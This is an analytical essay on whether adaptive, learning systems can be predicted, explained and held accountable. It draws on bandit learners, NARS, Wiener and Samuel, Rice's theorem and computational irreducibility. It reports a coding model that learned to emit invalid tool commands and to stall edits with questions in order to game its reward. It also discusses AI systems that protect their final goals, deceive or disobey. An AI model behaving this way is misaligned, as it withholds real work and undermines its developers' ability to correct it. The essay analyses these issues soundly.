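# Predictability and explainability of adaptive systems acting on incomplete information

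## What it means to predict and to explain a system that learns

An adaptive system is one whose response to the same input changes with experience. People and animals are adaptive systems, and so is some software, such as a ride-hailing company's program for matching drivers to riders, if it keeps adjusting to how earlier matches turned out. Adaptive systems nearly always act on incomplete information, meaning they must choose without all the facts that affect the outcome. The matching program, for example, cannot detect that a driver is about to go home. Many writers conclude from these two features that nobody can fully predict an adaptive system, and that people must therefore use judgement about it. Some also argue that this limits how transparent such a system can be, how well anyone can explain it, and how far anyone can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

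Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the observer wants to forecast, and also on how the system learns and what the observer gets to see. The observer is whoever tries to predict or explain the system: a developer, a user, a regulator or a rival.

Official definitions of adaptiveness agree fairly well. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a guide to applying the EU's AI Act, describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so that the same inputs may produce different results. A system can count as AI under the Act without being adaptive. The glossary of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, contrasts adaptive models with "locked" ones, which always give the same output for the same input and do not change with use.

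A system can react to its surroundings without being adaptive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates reacting from learning with the example of a thermostat, which reacts to the temperature all day through a rule that may never change. Random behavior does not make a system adaptive either. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same question may differ by chance alone. Such a model fails the FDA's test for a locked model without having learned anything. When someone calls a system unpredictable, it is therefore worth asking whether they mean that it learns or that its output is partly random.

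### Where the learning is kept

Training a model means adjusting its parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A frozen model's parameters no longer change once it is in use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and list famous cases. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had stopped learning before the match began.

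A language model whose parameters are frozen can still be part of an adaptive system, because its answers depend on all the text in its context, which grows as a conversation goes on. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, had them debate or read, and then asked the same question again, without changing any parameters. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety queries, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated positions had shifted, compared with 24.9% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Reading alone had a smaller effect, with the largest shift being 27.2%, in Grok 4's answers on political questions.

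Such a change is lost when the conversation ends unless software around the model saves something. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a system that saves a short rule in plain English after every conversation, which the model can look up later. The models handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each. When the system also received the correct solution after each failure, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Another model, Mistral Large, reached 1.6 times its starting rate when the system received only a verdict of right or wrong. Each model also did better with the rules the other had collected than with no memory at all. The learning was stored in a file, so an observer can read, copy or delete it.

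Systems whose parameters keep changing in use are rarer. Large language models are mostly static once released, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), because learning new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. By contrast, Lyft has matched drivers to riders since 2021 with an algorithm that updates itself from the results of its own matches, and the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' reactions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. The engineers at first discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so an invalid command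 could never earn a bad score. As a result, Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

Even Composer is frozen for the few hours between releases. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, distinguishes "learning", in which an algorithm works out a change, from "updating", in which the changed version goes into use. A gap between the two allows someone to test the new version before it affects a patient or customer, but a model that updates with every case has no such gap.

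The boundary between memory and weights can blur. *ENGRAM* (2026) presents a method that first stores an agent's experience in an external memory, then trains it into the weights, and removes the stored copy once a test shows that the model no longer needs it. This may be efficient, but it makes the system harder to inspect, because notes in English are much easier to inspect than weights. To predict what a frozen model will do, an observer needs the model and its input. If the system also has a memory, the observer needs its contents too, and if the parameters change, the observer must know which version is running.

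### A learner with two options

We can work all this out exactly for a very small adaptive system. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The learner's information is incomplete because it is not given these probabilities and observes only the reward from the option it chooses. It tries each option once, then always chooses the one with the higher average reward so far, or A if the averages are equal.

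Everything hangs on the first two tries.

| First try of A | First try of B | Probability | What the learner does afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | takes A for ever |
| fails | fails | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | takes A for ever |
| fails | pays | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | takes B for ever |
| pays | pays | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | depends on later payments |

In the row where A fails and B succeeds, A's average stays at 0 because the learner never tries A again. B's average may fall a long way, but after one success it can never reach 0. This copy of the learner will therefore keep choosing B, the worse option, forever, because only trying A could provide the evidence to correct it.

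Some of the copies for which both options succeeded on the first try will also settle on B. If A fails on its next two tries, its average drops to one third, while B's average tends towards one half and may never fall that low. So more than 20% of copies settle on the worse option.

Researchers call this learner the greedy algorithm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives the same trap as the classic example of the algorithm's failure. It cites proofs that the learner still has a substantial probability of falling into the trap even when it starts with many samples of each option. Taking more samples at the start would reduce the risk but not remove it.

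Language models can behave in much the same way. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them with the same odds. A model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and it saw the running record before each choice. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model each completed 30 runs of 50 rounds. In most runs, the model settled on one helper within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, and often it was the worse helper. Training on such problems does not reliably prevent this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that training improved models' results overall but also made them permanently abandon the best option more often than the untrained model did.

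To predict the toy greedy learner, an observer only needs to know the payments it has received, but to predict a language model, the observer also needs to know how the prompt presents them. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-4 a harder problem with five options. When the prompt listed the raw history, GPT-4 soon stopped choosing the best option altogether in more than 60% of runs. It explored properly when the prompt contained a hint to explore, a summary of each option's average and a request to reason step by step, but failed again without the summary.

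### Five things an observer might forecast

An action prediction forecasts exactly what a system will do in a given case. An observer who has only the code can predict the two-option learner's first two actions, which are always one try of each option, but not its third. An observer who also knows the true odds can say only that the third choice will be B with probability 0.2. If the observer has the log of payments as well, the third choice is certain. In the three rows of the table where the learner's course is fixed, every later choice is certain too. Where both options paid, the observer can predict only the next choice from the log, because later choices depend on payments that have not happened yet. The computer scientist Pei Wang makes the general point in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that an adaptive system's starting state and its experience can together determine everything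 it does.

The difference that the log makes has a size. The Brier score takes the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so that lower is better. Without the log, the best possible forecast of the third choice scores on average

0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16.

With the log, the score is 0. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines unpredictability along these lines, as the lowest average loss that any predictor within a given budget can reach. On that definition, unpredictability depends on both the system and the observer, so it makes little sense to call the learner unpredictable without saying who is forecasting.

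A statistical prediction is a forecast of how often a system will do something over many cases. In this example, the code and the odds are enough to make one. Out of 10,000 copies, about 2,000 will be stuck with B after two tries, and the count will rarely be off by more than 80, but nobody can say beforehand which copies they will be. That would not matter to an insurer covering all the copies, though it might matter to someone who owns only one.

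A validity prediction forecasts whether a system's output will be correct or safe, without forecasting the output itself. Someone who asks a language model for a marketing speech may want surprising wording but still need to know that the speech won't contain an insult. Validity prediction can also succeed when average performance is uninformative. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes several hypothetical self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. One fails on winding roads, while another fails in no discernible pattern. Passengers can use the first car safely by avoiding winding roads, but they can't tell which trips would be safe in the second.

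An observer may instead want to know the final total, which is easy to forecast even though the individual payments are not. Each payment from B is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin, but a copy stuck with B will collect about 500 over the next thousand rounds, and seldom more than 30 above or below that. A copy that takes A will collect about 600.

Finally, some forecasts are about what the system will never do. The learner will never choose a third option, because the code contains none, and it will never collect more than 1 in a round. These forecasts require no log or probabilities, and they hold for every history the learner could have.

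The claim that the learner is not fully predictable is therefore true of its third choice, for an observer without the log, but false of its limits. Writers in this field often prove one claim of this kind and then rely on another. Showing that nobody can forecast an adaptive system's exact actions does not show that nobody can say how often it will fail or what it will never do.

### Explanation, transparency and accountability

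A faithful explanation of a choice names what produced it. If two copies of the learner have the same code and face the same odds, but one takes A and the other takes B, the difference must come from their histories. It is correct to say that the second copy takes B because it prefers the option with the higher average, but the same rule makes the first copy take A. The explanation also has to say that, for the second copy, A failed the one time it was tried and B succeeded. The FDA's glossary describes explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, but explaining an adaptive system's choice also requires the history it learned from.

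People often ask for prediction, explanation, transparency and accountability together, but each can exist without the others. For example, someone who has watched a copy of a system choose option B five hundred times will correctly predict B for the next round, without knowing why the copy chooses it or having access to the code.

Accident reports often explain events that nobody predicted, and Composer is a milder example. The model began to put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it could not lose reward for code it did not write. The share of conversations in which it edited anything began to fall. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Their explanation is convincing, but it came after the behavior had appeared. Readers outside the company have to take it on trust, since the published account includes neither the reward function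 nor the data.

Transparency is access to facts about a system's design, data, state and records. Suppose the learner's owner publishes the code and the odds but deletes every log. Despite all that disclosure, an outsider could not explain why a particular copy takes B or predict which copies will. If the owner had published the logs and kept the odds secret, an outsider could have done both for most copies, so which facts are open matters more than how many.

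Accountability means that an identified person or body must answer for what a system does. A signed promise can be enough to establish it. A shop that runs the learner for its customers can promise to refund whatever they lose through B, even if it keeps no records and understands nothing about averages. The law can also require knowledge that is far from enough to predict what a system will do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the AI Act's rule on human oversight obliges a provider to document whether a system keeps learning after release and whether that learning changes how it behaves. A provider could fully meet that duty for the two-option learner without knowing what any one copy will do on its third turn.

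## The argument that adaptation itself rules out full prediction

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a thinking machine by starting with something like a child's mind, with very little in it, and teaching it. He warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing also expected a taught machine to make mistakes. He argued that learned processes never give complete certainty, because if they did, the machine could not unlearn them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) stresses that he wanted these mistakes to come from experience, not from a trick to make the machine look human.

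Later writers made a stronger claim, that adaptation itself puts a system beyond full prediction.

### A machine that beat its programmer

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up the question a decade later, by which time learning machines existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how IBM's checkers program worked. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as the pieces gained and the mobility of the rest. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights fitted the games it had won better than those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

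Wiener worried mainly about speed. He was willing to grant that people can eventually understand how any machine works, but they may not understand it until after the machine has finished its task. The owner of an automatic bottle factory running at maximum output might go bankrupt, with a stock of unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the launching of weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match the country's aims, the machine might win on points at the expense of the country's survival.

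Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. As extracted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel (1981), commenting on an older paper by Wiener, still accused him of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

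Samuel's rule for adjusting the weights and the games the program had played together determined the weights, so Samuel was right that the program's moves came from what had been put into it. But he could not have written those weights down in advance, and he lost to the program when it used them, so Wiener was right that its maker could not foresee its moves.

### Wang's argument

Pei Wang of Temple University makes the fullest version of the claim. Since the early 1990s he has been developing NARS, a reasoning program that he sees as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a human mind. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) explain in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* that the system has fixed processing power and memory, and that problems on any subject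 can arrive at any moment and may need answers soon. NARS therefore can't consider every possibility, and it deletes low-priority beliefs to save space.

No belief in NARS ever becomes certain. Each one carries two numbers that depend on the evidence so far. The frequency f is the share of the evidence that is positive, and the confidence c grows with the total amount of evidence w:

f = w⁺ / w and c = w / (w + 1),

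where w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence. Suppose a copy of NARS has met four swans, all white, and each counts as one unit of evidence. Its belief that swans are white has f = 1 and c = 4/5 = 0.8. It then meets six black swans. Now f = 4/10 = 0.4 and c = 10/11, or about 0.91. The same question about swans gets a different answer, although nobody has touched the program. And however many swans it meets, c stays below 1, so new evidence can always move the belief again.

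Wang concludes that an adaptive system has no fixed function from input to output for an observer to learn in advance. A conventional chess program has one, because its designer specified how to choose a move in any position. An adaptive system might learn chess without containing any chess-playing algorithm. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang adds that the system's way of solving problems may never become fixed.

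He then cites David Hume, who argued in 1748 that no reasoning can establish that the future will resemble the past. An adaptive system has only its past experience to go on, so some of its expectations will fail. But this is a poor reason to think that adaptive systems are especially hard to predict, because Hume's argument applies just as well to bridges, whose engineers have only past experience of how steel behaves. Wang himself thinks that in a world that changes unpredictably, a system that can't learn is worse off, because it can't update its knowledge when that knowledge goes out of date.

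### What an observer would have to know

The claim that there is no fixed function depends on what one counts as the input. If the input is only the current question x, an adaptive system's answer is not g(x) for any fixed g. But the answer can be written as G(s, h, x), where s is the system's starting state, h is everything it has experienced since, and G never changes. Wang grants this, and Turing had made much the same point when he said that a learning machine's basic rules stay the same and learning changes only lesser, temporary ones. In the swan example, an observer who knew which swans the program had met could work out 0.4 and 0.91 as easily as the program could.

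So adaptation makes the next answer depend on h, which the observer may not have, but does not by itself make that answer unpredictable. The owner of a software system can record every input and its arrival time, then replay the record on a copy, which nobody can do with a person. But such a record, like the two-option learner's log, is less useful for predicting behaviour further ahead.

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) hold that nobody can predict the middle-to-long-term behaviour of a fallible, adaptive system in a complex and unknown environment, even with the full source code. This is more defensible than a claim about every action, but it depends mostly on the environment being unknown.

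A program that never learns can be just as hard to predict. In his 1950 paper, Turing described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers by studying its replies to old ones. He did not present it as a learning program, and the difficulty came from the observer not having the code.

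Even knowing a system's code sometimes helps little. Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, gives the example of Rule 110, which operates on a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, according to a table with eight entries. Yet the patterns are so intricate that, according to Gershenson, nobody can know a later row without running the system. He attributes this to interactions creating new information that was absent from the starting conditions. That seems too strong, since the table and the first row together determine every later row. But an observer can evidently have all the information a prediction requires and still be unable to make it before the event. Wiener raised the same worry about speed, and there are mathematical proofs of related limits.

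### Whether the goals stay fixed

Wang thinks that we also cannot know what an adaptive system will be aiming at. In NARS, if the system has the goal C and believes that A leads to C, it acquires A as a derived goal. Those beliefs come from experience, so the derived goals also depend on experience and need not follow logically from anything the designer put in.

Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, works through an example on paper in which programmers want a system to avoid getting hurt and, as is customary, give it the goal "not hurt". From experience, the system believes that pressing a certain button generally leads to "not hurt" with a frequency of 0.9, but that pressing it when a light is on leads to "hurt" with a frequency of 0.7. The system derives the goal of pressing the button from the first belief. When the light comes on, the support for pressing (0.9) outweighs the support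 for holding back (0.7), so the system may press the button exactly when doing so is likely to hurt it.

This case is awkward for Samuel's reassurance that a machine's derived intentions follow from the programmer's by the programmer's own rules, because here they do and the programmer would still be appalled. But the case doesn't entirely support Wang either. Xu found the fault by analysing the logic, without having to raise a system and watch it, and proposes to fix it by changing the design to give the system a separate kind of goal for things to avoid.

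In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser put a more general objection to Wang. Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. He agreed that a system's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means to something else, will change with experience. But he argued, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an advanced system would have a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An observer who knows the final goal can then predict the outcome without predicting the steps. In his example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to finish the video game Super Mario Bros in half an hour or less, and an observer could be fairly sure that it would succeed.

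Wang never answered this objection directly. He had told Muehlhauser that he could not get access to Bostrom's paper, and after Muehlhauser spelled out the objection, he ended the exchange, saying that both of them had made their beliefs clear. He had given part of an answer in earlier messages, where he argued that even a fixed goal does not determine what a system brings about, because that also depends on its knowledge and resources. He also argued that the goals a system starts with need not be the ones that dominate its later decisions. Muehlhauser agreed that knowledge and resources matter, but thought that they mattered less the more of them a system had.

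Wang could also reply that Bostrom's argument assumes a system can tell which changes threaten its final goals. A system short of time and memory might gradually lose a final goal as derived goals displace it, without ever having a chance to defend it.

Who is right depends partly on whether learning can alter the final goals, which is up to the designer. The two-option learner changes its choices with experience but never its rule of taking the option with the higher average. Adaptation alone therefore doesn't make final goals drift, though it may well do so in a system built like NARS. Muehlhauser's kind of prediction also requires the observer to know the final goal, and he said that nobody knew how to tell a superintelligent machine to do what people want.

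### Education in place of design

Wang concluded that if a system's goals come largely from its experience, making it safe mostly means controlling that experience, especially early on. He told Muehlhauser that there is no way to design a safe AI, just as nobody can require parents to give birth only to a "safe baby" who will never become a criminal. He expected researchers to learn how to educate such systems largely by working with "baby AGIs", much as people learn to bring up children.

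Wang did not think education would guarantee safety either. Educators would have to control all of the system's experience, which is practically impossible, and people disagree about what goals to teach it. Even a well-taught system with good goals can do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. Wang advises making AI safer as best we can, using judgement that may turn out to be wrong.

However, the comparison with babies understates how much control a designer has. A designer can leave out some actions entirely, whereas parents cannot choose which actions their child will be capable of. For example, no experience could teach the two-option learner to choose a third option. Such limits are harder to find for a system meant to cope with anything, but Wang's argument does not rule them out.

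Bieger and colleagues describe how an AGI's teachers might emphasise peaceful ways of reaching goals, withhold harmful skills, watch for signs of rapid self-improvement, and let the system develop only as far as they were comfortable with. All this relies on AGI starting out in a fairly harmless, baby-like state. That is already a substantial prediction about how AGI will behave, yet Bieger and colleagues also hold that nobody can say much about its behaviour until there is one to study.

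Large language models hardly have this kind of infancy. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) compares the current method to civilising an adult raised by wolves. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of data, and only then teach it which responses people find acceptable. Minai thinks this leaves a thin layer of good behaviour over tendencies that may emerge later.

Evidence about teaching machines by reward is limited. Turing tried it on his own child machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Composer learned to send invalid commands even though Cursor's engineers chose its rewards. Both cases fit Wang's view that education offers no guarantee. But the engineers could trace Composer's behavior to one of their own decisions, so the result of a bad education could at least be explained.

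### Predicting patterns

In a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that some outcomes depend on so many particular facts that nobody could ever collect them all. An observer may still understand how outcomes of that type come about, which Hayek called "explanation of the principle", and may be able to predict a general pattern. His main example was Darwin's theory of evolution. Biologists can't use it to predict which species will appear next, but it does rule out some outcomes, and they would have to reconsider the theory if horses suddenly began to have foals with wings.

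Wiener's account of the checkers program gives an example of such a pattern. The program used the same strategy throughout the game. This works for most of a game of checkers, but not for the end, when few pieces remain and the main problem is to move them into position. Someone who understood the design could therefore have predicted the program's clumsy endgames without knowing any of its learned weights.

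Gershenson responds to the limits of prediction by building systems that can work without it. He estimates that nobody can forecast a vehicle's position in city traffic much more than two minutes ahead, because so much depends on other drivers, pedestrians and the state of the road. His traffic lights therefore give preference to the street with higher demand, rather than relying on predictions of when the average flow of vehicles will reach each junction. Vehicles on a quieter street wait a little longer, which gives others time to join them. Once the group is big enough, it can trigger a green light before it reaches the next junction. The lights synchronize without communicating with one another, and he reports that waiting times drop by more than 50%.

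A city deciding whether to install these lights would care much more about waiting times than about which lights will be green at ten past five, which nobody could predict. The example is less helpful for systems that learn, because Gershenson's traffic lights apply the same local rules every day. He counts any system as adaptive if it changes its behaviour when something disturbs it, which includes a thermostat. If the lights also rewrote their rules from experience, the pattern of waiting times could change, and the city would have to keep checking that the old figures still held.

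### What people expect of one another

People already live with other people, who are adaptive systems they can't fully predict. Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that people should expect no more of AGI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals. An agent meets this standard, which he calls bounded alignment, if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, even if it isn't the best possible.

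He argues that usefulness and safety conflict. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would have to handle situations that nobody had foreseen, so it would need autonomy, imagination and the ability to keep learning. Those abilities would also allow it to deceive or disobey. Factory tests would not establish its safety as they do for a computer or an aircraft, because it would keep changing after it left the factory.

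The definition doesn't give a number for "almost always", and the number matters. If a million agents each take a thousand actions a day, and 99.9999% of those actions are acceptable, there are still a thousand unacceptable actions every day. One person taking a thousand actions a day, with the same share of them acceptable, would do something unacceptable about once in three years.

Bounded alignment is also a statistical prediction, so someone has to be able to make it. With people, we rely on their past behavior and what we know of human nature. Minai points out that this works, up to a point, even with animals. We understand why a bee stings when someone swats at it, because we too fight back when attacked. He expects AGI to be far more inscrutable, since it would share neither our biology nor our needs. That weakens his comparison considerably. We may tolerate unpredictable people because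 we understand them fairly well, but that doesn't mean we should tolerate equally unpredictable machines that we understand much less.

Minai proposes making the machines less alien by building them more like animals and teaching them values in stages from the beginning, as owners house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes too complex. His position paper reports no experiment on whether this would work. He concedes that even values taught this way may break down under stress or bad influence, as they can in people.

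## Proofs about computer programs and about agents smarter than the observer

Wang and Minai argue from the nature of learning systems, and neither offers a proof. Writers on AI often cite proofs that prediction has limits. Most of these proofs are not about learning, and each rules out only a particular kind of forecast.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stops if it outputs "runs forever". Either output would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

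Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended this to nearly every question about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, that is, one that some programs have and others lack. The theorem does not cover questions about the program's text, such as how long it is.

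*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose, for example, that the property is "insults the user for at least one input". For any program X and input w, we can write a new program that, whatever the user types, silently runs X on w and prints an insult if that run ends. The new program insults users if and only if X stops on w. A procedure that could always identify insulting programs could therefore also determine whether X stops on w, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

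The proof rules out only a single procedure that works for every program and always gives an answer. It is still possible to settle the question for a particular program. For example, reading the two-option learner's code is enough to show that it will never choose a third option. A checker can also return "don't know", and a cautious buyer can refuse every program that gets that result, though this means refusing some harmless ones.

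Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people want. But they point out that developers could build models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would rather guarantee alignment through the architecture than check for it afterwards, and they want every model to be guaranteed to halt. The proposal requires first defining human values precisely enough to prove anything about them, which is itself a hard problem.

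Rice's theorem also does not apply to questions with a time limit. One can find out whether a program prints an insult within its first million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that undecidability concerns the final outcome after a possibly infinite number of steps, and in one of his examples 36 steps are enough to answer the question. A frozen language model with a cap on the length of its prompts and answers always stops, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking it. Checking every prompt is impractical, however, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens.

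People often leave out these limits when they apply the theorem to AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites the theorem in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who say that we cannot verify that a piece of code will always behave as desired without executing it. But people prove properties of individual programs without running them, and running a program for a year does not show that it will behave as desired the next year.

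A related claim is that nobody could contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), because no program can always recognise in advance that another will do harm. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) traces this claim to Rice's theorem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes it, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide that an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding this may be logically possible.

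Rice's proof does not depend on whether a program learns, so the theorem applies to payroll software as fully as to adaptive systems. Like any web server, an adaptive system meant to run indefinitely is closer to the theorem's conditions than a single reply from a frozen model.

### Processes with no short cut

For some processes, an observer who knows the rules and starting conditions exactly can compute the outcome only by going through almost as many steps as the process does. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. He contrasts it with chaos, where the observer fails to predict the outcome because they lack complete information about the starting conditions.

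Wolfram's argument that such processes exist uses universal systems, which can carry out any computation any other computer can, given the right starting state. If a machine could always forecast a universal system in far fewer steps than the system takes, it would in effect have to forecast itself in fewer steps than it takes, because the universal system can emulate it. Rule 110, the row of cells that Gershenson uses as an example, is universal. Wolfram suspects that irreducibility is common in nature, but proofs are scarce. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 simplest rules of this type, Rule 110.

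The definition is also rather loose, since it is not always clear how to compare the running times of different machines. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) proposes a formula for "prediction efficiency", which divides the distance between the forecast and the actual state by the computing resources used. The paper claims that for an irreducible system this ratio tends to zero as forecasts reach further ahead. But a perfect forecast has a distance of zero, so the formula, taken literally, gives the most accurate forecasts the lowest efficiency.

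Irreducibility limits how many steps an observer can skip, but an observer with a copy of the program, its inputs and a computer ten times as fast can still get the result in a tenth of the time. If the inputs do not exist yet, a copy does not help, but this is equally true of simple programs.

Often an observer does not need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for simpler rules that describe the same automaton (a row of cells with its rule) at a larger scale. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N, looked only at every Nth row, and gave each block a single value, which throws information away. Call this blurring C. They then searched for a rule B that makes it irrelevant whether one runs the original rule A and blurs the result, or blurs first and runs B:

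C(A applied N × t times to the row) = B applied t times to C(the row),

for every starting row and every t.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only when all three of its cells are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. An unbroken run of exactly 30 ones that lines up with ten blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three rows and is gone after 15 rows. An observer can work this out without following individual cells, but this doesn't predict the finer patterns.

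They found larger-scale descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether this was due to a lack of computing power or some deeper reason. Rule 146 is only a suggestive case, because nobody had proved that it is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the forecast they found for it is trivial. The sequence 01010 may occur in the first row, but the rule can never produce it afterwards.

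Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 possible values per cell whose designers had left part of the rule table open. If the open entries are filled in suitably, blocks of two cells follow a rule that copies each block's value from one step to the next. An observer can therefore forecast three kinds of lasting structure indefinitely, even though the system can carry out any computation. The paper's numerical experiments suggest that almost every automaton has some simpler description at a large enough scale, but this remains a conjecture.

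*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and holds that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the right variables and is not absolute. Its example is the gas law pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas although nobody can follow its molecules. The law works for predicting pressure, but no choice of variables will help someone who needs the position of one molecule. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the valid simpler descriptions depend on the system, and the observer can only choose among those. An AI system's large-scale behaviour may not be enough to predict whether it will harm a particular customer.

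### An agent that defies predictions

The program that defeats Turing's checker does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that people could defeat predictions in much the same way, and that programming a computer to do so would be simple. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a predictor and a chooser with at least two options. The chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. It knows all the predictor's data and has time to work out what they imply before choosing.

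Suppose the data correctly imply that the chooser will turn left. The chooser also works this out and turns right, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applies to every other option, so the data imply either a false prediction or none at all.

Scriven also held that, quantum effects aside, such a choice can in principle be explained exactly even though it cannot be predicted, because we can learn afterwards what caused it. He also considered a bystander who forecasts that the chooser will not do what the predictor said. With two options, this forecast identifies the choice, but with a hundred it rules out only one. To defy the bystander as well, the chooser needs a third option, since a chooser with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong.

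In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosophers David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson point out that this argument depends on an unstated premise that both the predictor and the chooser can finish their calculations. How much each must calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other to finish. A predictor with 1,000 steps can then predict a chooser with 900 but not one with 1,100, and no pair of numbers allows both to finish. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction and cannot defy it.

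Scriven has therefore shown that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it, but not that there could be a chooser who defeats every predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time does not save the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish unless the hidden premise is true.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a version of the puzzle without this race. A box has a red light and a green light, and it flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". Such a box is deterministic and easy to build. Yet a predictor who must reveal its forecast to the box will always be wrong, however much it knows and however fast it calculates, because the forecast is one of the causes of the flash and the box never flashes the colour it is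 given.

If a friend feeds the box "green" while the observer writes "red" in a notebook that the box never reads, the observer is right every time. Ismael agrees that the box is easy to predict when somebody else supplies its input. The paradox therefore depends on the prediction reaching the agent before it acts. Usually someone has to reveal the prediction to the agent. Scriven's chooser works it out by repeating the predictor's calculation, but that works only if the chooser can out-calculate the predictor.

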